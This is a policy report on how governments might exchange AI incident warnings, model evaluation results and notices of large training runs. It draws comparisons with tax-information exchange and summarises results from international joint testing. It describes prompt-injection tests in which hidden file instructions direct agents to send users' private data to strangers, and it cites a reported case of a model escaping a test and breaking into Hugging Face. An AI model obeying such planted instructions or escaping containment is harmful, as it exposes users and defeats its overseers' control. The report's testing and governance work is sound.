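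Authorities would need to exchange other information differently. Detailed analyses of causes arrive late and contain the most sensitive material, so they are better shared on request. Governments could report minor failures as quarterly totals once they use the same categories, and the OECD's framework is good enough to start with.

Someone would also have to read the warnings and act on them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked plans for responding to AI incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security, ahead of systems for sharing information about incidents. A small AI institute probably has nobody on duty at weekends, but national cyber-incident teams are used to working then. Governments could name those teams as the contact points for urgent notices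 and let the AI authorities take over on Monday.

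## Could evaluation results be exchanged automatically?

Authorities could probably send each other short records of finished tests automatically once a model is on the market. Sending everything they know, or sharing results before release, would be much harder. Secrecy is part of the reason. Another is that a test score can mislead a reader who does not know how the tester got it, whereas an incident warning can be useful even if it is vague.

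### What governments hold

Governments get evaluation results by testing models themselves and by collecting developers' own reports.

Most government testing depends on agreements with companies. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, eight large developers agreed to let the British institute check their models before launch. A year later The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the institute had struggled to get access. The American institute reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Canadian institute has since signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

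In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published joint reports. This was probably easy to agree because both institutes already had access to the models, so neither was revealing a company's secrets to an outsider. An exchange that included Kenya or Japan would not have the advantage of shared access.

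In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on sale there, though they can take up to 15 more business days if they first send an interim version. The report covers the model's abilities, the risks the developer considered, the tests and the safeguards. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can judge the results themselves.

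The Office should receive the report unredacted unless national security law requires the developer to redact it. That exception could matter a lot if the US government classifies more of what American developers know about their models. Developers also write these reports themselves. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, although the Office can still demand information from it under the AI Act.

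#### What the American framework adds

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a third source of results. It directed security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and restrict disclosure.

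Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments, so it neither provides for nor forbids sending them results. The United States could probably send classified results only to governments with which it already shares secrets, and the nondisclosure terms might also require the developer's consent.

The unpublished framework that implements the order might show whether evaluation results could be exchanged automatically. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release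 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Foreign authorities may also have lost a source of information they could use without an agreement. In June the Trump administration reportedly told a testing body affiliated with the Commerce Department, presumably CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

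### What happened when institutes tested the same models

The network of institutes has run joint tests since 2024, mainly to learn how to test. These tests are the best evidence on whether one authority could rely on another's results.

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers all ran Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on the same public tests. On school mathematics, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers from the model's output and to limits on the length of that output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

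The gap was wider on a reading test that included some unanswerable questions and scored the model on both how many of the answers it found and how many of its answers were right. The American team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explains that this gap came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions.

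A second exercise, in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

#### The third exercise, on agents

The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. All nine members of the network other than the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two strands.

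Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The team gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools. Singapore ran all the tests, two other models judged the results, and people at the various institutes then judged them independently.

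The larger agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. These figures are rough because the team ran each combination of model and language only once. The larger agent's overall English score is 57% in the Canadian team's chapter but 60% in the French team's, perhaps because they treated unclear cases differently.

Britain led the strand on cyberattacks, and the British institute, the EU AI Office and the Australian team ran the tests. They used two openly available models, Model E and Model F, and two sets of hacking puzzles, one of 40 and one of 79, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The agents normally had ten attempts at each puzzle. After checking that their setups matched, the three teams varied different conditions, such as the tools available and the amount of text the model could produce.

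This division of labour was efficient, but it meant the third exercise did not measure how far institutes' results diverge when they test the same thing independently. Singapore and Korea measured this a year later.

#### Singapore and Korea, 2026

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) tested whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. The Singaporean and Korean institutes wrote six scenarios each. In one, an agent has to email meeting minutes to another company without revealing that its own side is considering a lawsuit.

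Both institutes ran all 12 scenarios on the same three models, ten times each, with the same scoring criteria and the same judge model, but they built their test systems separately. The table shows how often an agent completed the whole task correctly and handled all the information safely.

| Scenarios from | Model | Singapore's system | Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
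| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and both systems rank the models in the same order. In the sixth pair, the figures differ by 23 points. If Singapore had sent only its own figure for Model B, a Korean official might have thought the model much more dependable than the Korean tests suggested.

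Results on individual measures also differed. On the Korean scenarios, Model C met 90% of the criteria for doing the task correctly in Singapore's system and 74% in Korea's. One possible reason is that Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs of these scenarios because the agents hit a step limit, while no run in Korea's system hit its limit. The institutes also simulated the user differently, and Korea connected some agents to live services, while Singapore used copies of them.

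These two institutes had worked together for months and agreed on almost everything in advance. Authorities that exchange results without that preparation will probably see larger gaps.

### Why a score needs its conditions

Correct scores for the same model can differ substantially depending on the number of attempts. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%, which is the figure a hospital should care more about.

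The opposite is true for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of ten. Its single-attempt score would be 10%, but an attacker can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In the third exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not others, so its score depended heavily on how the testers counted.

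The choice of test affected results more than anything else the cyber strand varied. Model E succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at the easier set of puzzles and about a tenth of its attempts at the harder set. A rating of "good at hacking" or "poor at hacking" would therefore depend on the puzzles as much as on the model.

Tools have a less obvious effect. When the testers removed the agents' tool for running Python code directly, success rates fell only slightly, because the agents found workarounds. But on the easier puzzles, Model E used 13 times as much text as before, and Model F 120 times as much. A tester who set a tighter limit on text would have recorded many more failures.

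Technical faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One puzzle's instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Not all of these failures were the testers' fault, because the agents could often have found another way to the answer.

Scoring adds its own uncertainty. In the fraud and leakage strand, one judging model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Singapore and Korea later got much closer agreement by replacing general judgments with narrow questions, such as whether an email contained a password. Their judge agreed with people on 96% to 99% of criteria in the runs they checked.

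A good safety score can also result from an agent's lack of skill. The Canadian team found that agents were sometimes less likely to follow hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English. This was because they were worse at using the tools in Farsi and often failed to complete the harmful task, not because they were more cautious. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, but an authority that received only the score would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

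### What the network has agreed

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is advice for independent evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score.

The document adds practical advice to the principles the members had already agreed. Evaluators should score every model by the same criteria. They can adjust the instructions for each model to find out what it can do at its best, but they should make those adjustments on one part of the test and report results from another. They should run each question several times and check a sample of the automatic scores against human judgments.

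The document's list of what to record is its most useful part for exchange. The list includes the model's version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and the full logs. The host matters because companies can serve the same model in compressed form or with a shorter memory, which can change how it behaves.

However, the members left out much of what a foreign authority would most want to know. The document does not cover tests of agents, attempts to get past safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. The members have said they will turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

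The members also set no minimum number of attempts, and they left open what evaluators with little money should do first and whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice. If a model does not mention that it has noticed a test, nobody can reliably tell whether noticing it changed the model's behavior. The members did not agree on a common form either. At their earlier meeting in San Diego, they had not reached consensus on how flexible report templates should be, although CAISI has its own template.

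### A minimum record

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators explain at least the purpose of the test, its method, the model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It also illustrates why they should report uncertainty. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar ones, so another model that scores 87% might not be better.

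The Canadian institute also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It would let evaluators send even methods for getting past safeguards to members of the network over a secure channel. This allows more sharing than Thurnherr's scheme, which keeps unreleased results among close allies.

A minimum record for exchange could adapt the Canadian list and add what access the tester had and what information the sender withheld. The table shows this record for an invented test and compares it with a bank record under the CRS.

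| Field | Invented example | Nearest item in a bank record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version number; name of the company that hosted it | Account holder's name and tax number |
| Access | Released model; safeguards off; tester could not see the model's internal reasoning | None |
| Purpose | Can the model break into an office network unaided? | None, because every record has the same purpose |
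| Method | 40 tasks, ten attempts each; tools and length limit; automatic scoring, with people checking one run in ten | None, because the CRS sets the method for all banks |
| Result | 30% of attempts succeeded; the model solved 22 of 40 tasks at least once | Balance and income |
| Uncertainty | 19% to 41% of attempts on similar tasks; two tasks may have been faulty | None |
| What the sender withheld | Tasks, prompts and logs; named security agencies can ask for them | None, because the sender passes on everything the bank reported |
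| Tester's interests | Developer gave free access and commented on a draft | Name of the bank |

Five of the eight fields have no equivalent in a bank record, and a reader needs them to interpret the result. A Danish official can convert Singapore dollars into kroner with one multiplication, but nobody can convert a score from ten attempts with safeguards off into a score from one attempt with safeguards on. A person would have to read each record, as with the tax rulings that European officials rarely used.

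The volume should be manageable, since an institute that finishes 50 tests a year could send 50 records of a page or two each. Identifying the model should be easier than matching a tax record to a taxpayer, provided that developers give each version a fixed number and do not change it without notice.

The records would be particularly useful to the EU AI Office, which could compare an institute's test with the developer's model report, much as a tax office compares a bank record with a tax return. This would provide part of the independent check that is missing when developers report on themselves. Officials would have to interpret differences cautiously, though, because the 23-point gap between Singapore and Korea arose without anyone hiding anything. A similar gap between a developer and an institute would justify asking for an explanation, but not accusing the developer of concealment.

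### When to send results, and how much

Governments would still have to choose what triggers a record and how much detail goes with it.

#### All results, as soon as they exist

If authorities sent every result immediately, including those from unreleased models, foreign governments could prepare before a model was released. For example, a government that learnt three weeks before a launch that a model could find flaws in hospital software could warn its hospitals to update their software. Sending every result would also prevent authorities from sharing only those that suited them or their countries' companies.

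Automatic exchange would endanger the voluntary access on which most results depend, because developers could switch to a tester that did not share their results. A member with no frontier developer would gain a good deal from the rule, but only for a short time, until there were fewer results to share.

An exchange of all results would also include incorrect ones. The network advises evaluators to begin with small trial runs to find mistakes, and Singapore's first mathematics score in the 2024 pilot was more than six points too low. An automatic exchange would spread such errors before the testers found them, unless it covered only results that the sender had marked as final.

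#### Results after release

A rule that sent the full results on the day a model was released would be simpler to operate. Release is a public event, so officials would not have to judge when to send the results, just as tax officials do not have to judge when the year ends. The rule would also protect a company's launch plans, and developers in the EU already have to finish their model reports around the time of release.

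If results were exchanged on release, users and attackers would get the model on the same day as the foreign authority got the warning. What counts as release is also not clear-cut. A developer may first offer a model to a few trusted partners, or use it internally for months, and some models never go on general sale.

Some results also become more dangerous after release. The instructions that made a model attack a power grid are of little use to criminals who cannot run the model, but once they can, they could use those instructions to mount an attack. A rule that allowed all results to be sent abroad on launch day would therefore adequately protect commercial secrets but create security risks.

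#### Summaries, with detail on request

Under this rule, the sender would pass on the minimum record automatically, but would share the prompts, tasks and logs only when a partner asked for them, explained why it needed them and showed that it could protect them. Tax offices similarly use a bank record to decide whose statements to request. The rule would also suit the signatories of the Paris declaration, who have already agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

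Sharing only a summary requires the recipient to trust whoever writes it. In the third exercise, the detailed analysis found that Model E did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, and that Model F was hardly affected. The summary of key findings swaps the two models. Careful writers with no reason to mislead anyone made this mistake, and a reader can spot it only because the full analysis is there as well. A summary by someone with a motive to play down a result would be harder to check, a problem similar to the one METR had with redactions.

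A sender could also ignore requests, or refuse them so often that other authorities received only summaries. An agreement would need to set a deadline for answering, perhaps 30 days, and require senders to give a reason for refusing. Some summaries would also be too sensitive to send to every authority, because the result alone could help an attacker.

If the trigger is the model's release, the best rule is probably for each authority to send a minimum record of every final test of a released model within, say, ten days of the launch or of finishing the test, whichever is later. If a result would help an attacker, the authority would leave the score blank and give the reason, so that partners knew the test existed and could ask about it through security channels. An authority that found something alarming before release would still have to decide case by case whom to warn.

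Members could start without new laws if they put the rule into their testing agreements. A standard clause could state that the institute will send the minimum record to named governments on release, after letting the developer correct errors of fact but not veto the result. A company would have to raise any objection before the test, without knowing whether the result would embarrass it. The AI Office could send records of its own tests to foreign regulators if it decided that the AI Act's confidentiality rules allowed this. The model reports should not be exchanged, because they contain far more about a company's methods than another government needs, and developers would write less in them if they expected other governments to read them.

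## Could notifications of training runs be exchanged automatically?

A notice that a developer is training a very large model needs little more than a name, a date and a number, so it is more like a bank record than an incident report or an evaluation result is. Governments could easily exchange such notices if they had them, but only the EU now requires developers to give notice of large training runs. If the notices were exchanged yearly, as tax information is, they would arrive long after the training had ended.

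### Who must give notice, and when

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, if that comes first, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers usually know early because large runs take considerable planning and chips are allocated in advance, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

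A developer can argue in its notice that the model does not belong in the most tightly supervised class. If the developer sends no notice, the Commission can still put the model in that class, and can now also fine the developer.

The duty may not cover every run. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and excludes those it uses only for research, development or prototyping beforehand. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that this makes it unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A developer that trained a model only for its own use might claim that it did not have to notify Brussels.

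The United States had a broader requirement for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned ones. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's own framework of June 2026 applies much later, when a model's training is normally over. PPC Land reported that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release instead of 30. The framework also covers models based on their cyber ability, which nobody can test until the model exists.

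California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law covers a company once it starts a training run that it expects to pass 10^26 FLOP, including the computing used for later retraining. But the company does not have to tell the state that the run has begun.

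| Rule | What triggers it | When the authority hears | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP | Before or during training, if the developer obeys the deadline | In force; fines since August 2026 |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Before and during training | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US framework of 2026 | A classified measure of cyber ability | After training, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
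| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including retraining | After training, through summaries of internal risks and a public report at release | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | After training | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Korea, AI Basic Act | Very large models | When the developer submits its safety results; no separate notice of a run | In force |
| China, rules of 2023 | A generative AI service for the public | After training, before launch | In force |

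Congress has not filled the gap. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits, incident reports and descriptions of each model. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) does not list notice of training among the bill's requirements.

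The SAFE AI Act, a draft published in early December, would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would let CAISI make developers set limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on computing unless developers regularly reported how much they used. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

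A California bill would produce those figures sooner. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Large developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, reducing risk and serving customers, and an independent party would check them. The bill would also cap the computing used to build more capable systems.

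#### What the EU has disclosed

The Commission does not appear to have published the number of notices it has received. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of the models in the most tightly supervised class, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission would not comment when journalists asked in September which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

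According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Huxiu reported that more than 30 companies received one, but the Commission has not published the full list. The Office might have sent the requests because the notices contained too little information, though a new enforcer would probably have written to everyone anyway.

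### How to measure a run

The simplest way to count FLOP is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each sustains per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second perform 10^19 per second in total, so they reach 10^25 FLOP after a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, and 10^26 after about 116 days.

| Chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
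|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 11.6 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days |

The last row is the realistic one for the biggest developers. By early 2025, frontier development was using close to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). With 100,000 chips, a developer that waited until it passed 10^25 FLOP and then took the full two weeks allowed could finish a 10^26 FLOP run before notifying the European Commission.

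Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips, so the speed they sustain is lower than their top speed. A chip with a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second that works at 40% of it sustains 10^15. An official who calculated a run's total operations from the top speed would get 2.5 times the true figure.

Developers can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a common type of language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP.

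An authority could use one method to check the other. If a developer claimed to have done that run in 58 days on ten thousand of these chips, the chips would have had to operate at about 80% of their top speed, which is high enough to justify asking the developer about it. The check works only if everyone uses the same counting rules, for example on whether to include failed attempts and training after the main run.

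### How far the likeness to a bank record goes

Few companies would have to report. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a "handful of companies" made models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2024, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of euros a run. Even if every company that receives requests from the AI Office trained such models, authorities would have a few dozen companies to supervise, whereas tax authorities have had to check tens of thousands of banks and funds.

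The notice would also be easier to read than an evaluation result, because the reader needs only to know what the sender counted.

But unlike a bank record, which covers a year that has ended, a notice describes a plan. The developer may postpone the run, stop it early or extend it, so without corrections the recipient's records would soon include runs that never happened.

A safety authority also has no rule for calculating how dangerous a training run is from its FLOP count, as a tax office has for calculating the tax due on a given amount of interest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on large runs an imprecise way to reduce risk.

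Thresholds also become outdated quickly. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown 350 million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years, and many more companies would have to report. The European Commission says the EU's threshold is "currently under review".

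The tax model of automatic exchange fails most clearly on timing. If notices of training runs followed its timetable, a notice of a 10^26 FLOP run on ten thousand chips could arrive seventeen months after the run had finished.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Few people care about a bank customer's balance, but a rival who knows that a developer will start a very large run in March can guess when the next model will appear and roughly what it will cost. Developers sometimes publish such plans, as Anthropic did in November when it announced when its next run would start, but a government exchange would stop them from choosing when to disclose.

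### Ways round the threshold

Some tax evaders moved their money to countries outside the system, and a developer could do the same with its computing. The EU rule limits the benefit of moving because it applies to any model placed on the EU market, wherever it was trained. A duty on companies that run data centres would be easier to escape, since it would bind only those in countries that adopted it.

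Splitting a run has a similar effect. A developer could spread 10^26 FLOP over twelve data centres, each doing about 8 × 10^24. The developer would still owe a notice for the total, but each data centre's share would fall below even the EU's threshold. Splitting makes training less efficient, since distant chips take longer to pass data to each other. Exchange could help most here, because the authorities could add up the parts if data-centre companies also reported smaller runs.

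Exchanging notifications would not reveal a capable model whose training stayed below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of the stronger model's ability with far less computing. A distillation run of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would take the ten thousand chips about 28 hours. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training.

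Treaty proposals differ widely on which training runs to ban, license or monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, which is 10^25 FLOP in two proposals and 10^22 FLOP in the third.

The third threshold is probably too low for a notification system. Sixteen chips at the speed used above would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so universities and small companies would have to report frequently. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are for runs on thousands of chips over several months, and might not work for smaller runs. A higher threshold would miss some dangerous models, but authorities could at least check the reports they received.

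### Could cloud companies do what banks do?

Cloud companies bill customers for computing time, so they have records of its use, much as banks have records of accounts. Governments could require them to report any customer whose use looked like a large training run.

Biden's order came close to this. Companies had to report clusters of chips that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had links faster than 100 gigabits a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP within 11.6 days. The condition on links limited the requirement to chips that could work together on one model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. It had not finished that rule either when Trump revoked the order.

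*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes from this episode that governments can run such a system and cloud companies can supply the reports, but that nobody has tested whether the reports stay accurate when people try to cheat. None of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to confirm the amount of computing or find undisclosed runs.

Cloud companies also know less about their customers' activity than banks do. A bank knows what interest it paid, but a cloud company may know only that a customer used ten thousand chips for two weeks, which could mean training a model or answering millions of users' questions. To find out which, it would have to look at the customer's work, and customers pay partly for the assurance that it will not.

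A bigger weakness is that some of the largest developers own the data centres they use. Google trains its models on its own chips, so no outside company has billing records to report. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. These firms would have more reason to protect their customers than an ordinary bank has.

Chip makers are a weaker source still, because they know who bought their chips but not necessarily where the chips went. In early December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about chips that had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues. A chip maker that can't track its chips across a border can't report what someone trains on them, although an authority could still use its sales records to identify which companies to ask.

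Outside auditors might fill part of the gap for developers that own their chips. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If those auditors also compared the developer's FLOP count with its chip inventory and electricity bills, a foreign authority would have a second assessment of that count.

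Another advantage of cloud reports is that the tax rule on destinations would work for them. If a Korean developer rented ten thousand chips in Norway for four months, the Norwegian cloud company would report this to its own government, which would send the record to Korea. Korean officials, who have no other view into a Norwegian data centre, could then check whether the developer had told them about the run. Norway would have something to send even if it had no frontier developers. Only the developer's home country would learn anything, though, and its government might want the run kept quiet.

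### What exchange would add to a pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

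Other governments can only rely on the company's own account of all this. Anthropic has argued that a wider pause would require participation by the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

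Exchanged notices would supply some of that. Anthropic would have given notice of a run planned for November, then corrected the date to January, and faced a fine if either statement was false. Foreign authorities would also see whether Anthropic's rivals had started large runs in the meantime. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each developer would lose ground by slowing down alone. Governments could ease this problem without naming any developer by confirming each month that no member had received notice of a run above an agreed size.

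A missing notice, however, is weak evidence that a developer has paused unless the authority would have caught a hidden run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty between the United States and China, would therefore place inspectors from both countries at the training site and require their approval for runs above a monitoring threshold. Governments willing to accept those terms would have little need to exchange notices, and few seem willing.

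Notices would also track the less important part of what Anthropic promised, which was to postpone a training run. Its smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that postponing the run would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop further capabilities. From the same modelling, Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to that rule as AI came to automate research, it would delay AI that matches top human researchers by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four.

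These estimates depend on a speculative model of AI progress, but their order seems plausible, since a company that keeps experimenting loses little by starting one run late. Training notices could not confirm that a developer had followed the 14-day rule. To check this, authorities would need figures on how the developer divides its computing, as in the Becker bill, or evaluators working inside the company.

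Amodei's essay proposes a law that would require developers to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model. A developer that had to write such an assessment could send a short notice of the training run with it, with almost no extra work.

### A possible notice

The notice should give ranges instead of exact figures wherever a range is enough for planning.

| Field | Invented example |
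|---|---|
| Reference and version | Run 3 of 2027, version 1 |
| Developer and contact | Company name; a named officer |
| Start | March 2027 |
| Expected length | Two to four months |
| Size | Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP |
| Kind of run | New model, or further training of an existing one |
| Where | Countries of the data centres; whether the developer owns or rents the chips |
| Who has checked the figures | Cloud company, auditor or nobody |

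It would leave out the number of chips, the training data, the design of the model and its name.

**Deadline.** Developers would file at least 30 days before starting any run that they expect to pass 10^26 FLOP, and the authority would send the notice abroad within a week. They have to file before the run starts because the biggest clusters can finish one in less than two weeks. Developers would send a correction if the start date moved by more than two weeks or the run's size fell outside the range they had given, and a final version within 14 days of the run's end. Authorities could exchange records of runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP every three months, since they would use these mainly to detect split runs and see how many companies were approaching the frontier.

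Before a model's release, notices would go only to authorities that collect the same information under their own law and have passed a security assessment. Records from cloud companies would go to the developer's home country, however many authorities were in the group. After release, the sender could publish a short version of the notice, because it would no longer be secret that the company had trained the model.

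Only the EU would meet the first condition today, so this exchange could not start until a second government passed a reporting law. The United States matters most, because the largest developers are there, but Japan, Norway or Singapore could act first by requiring their data-centre companies to report large runs. They would then have notifications to exchange with the EU.
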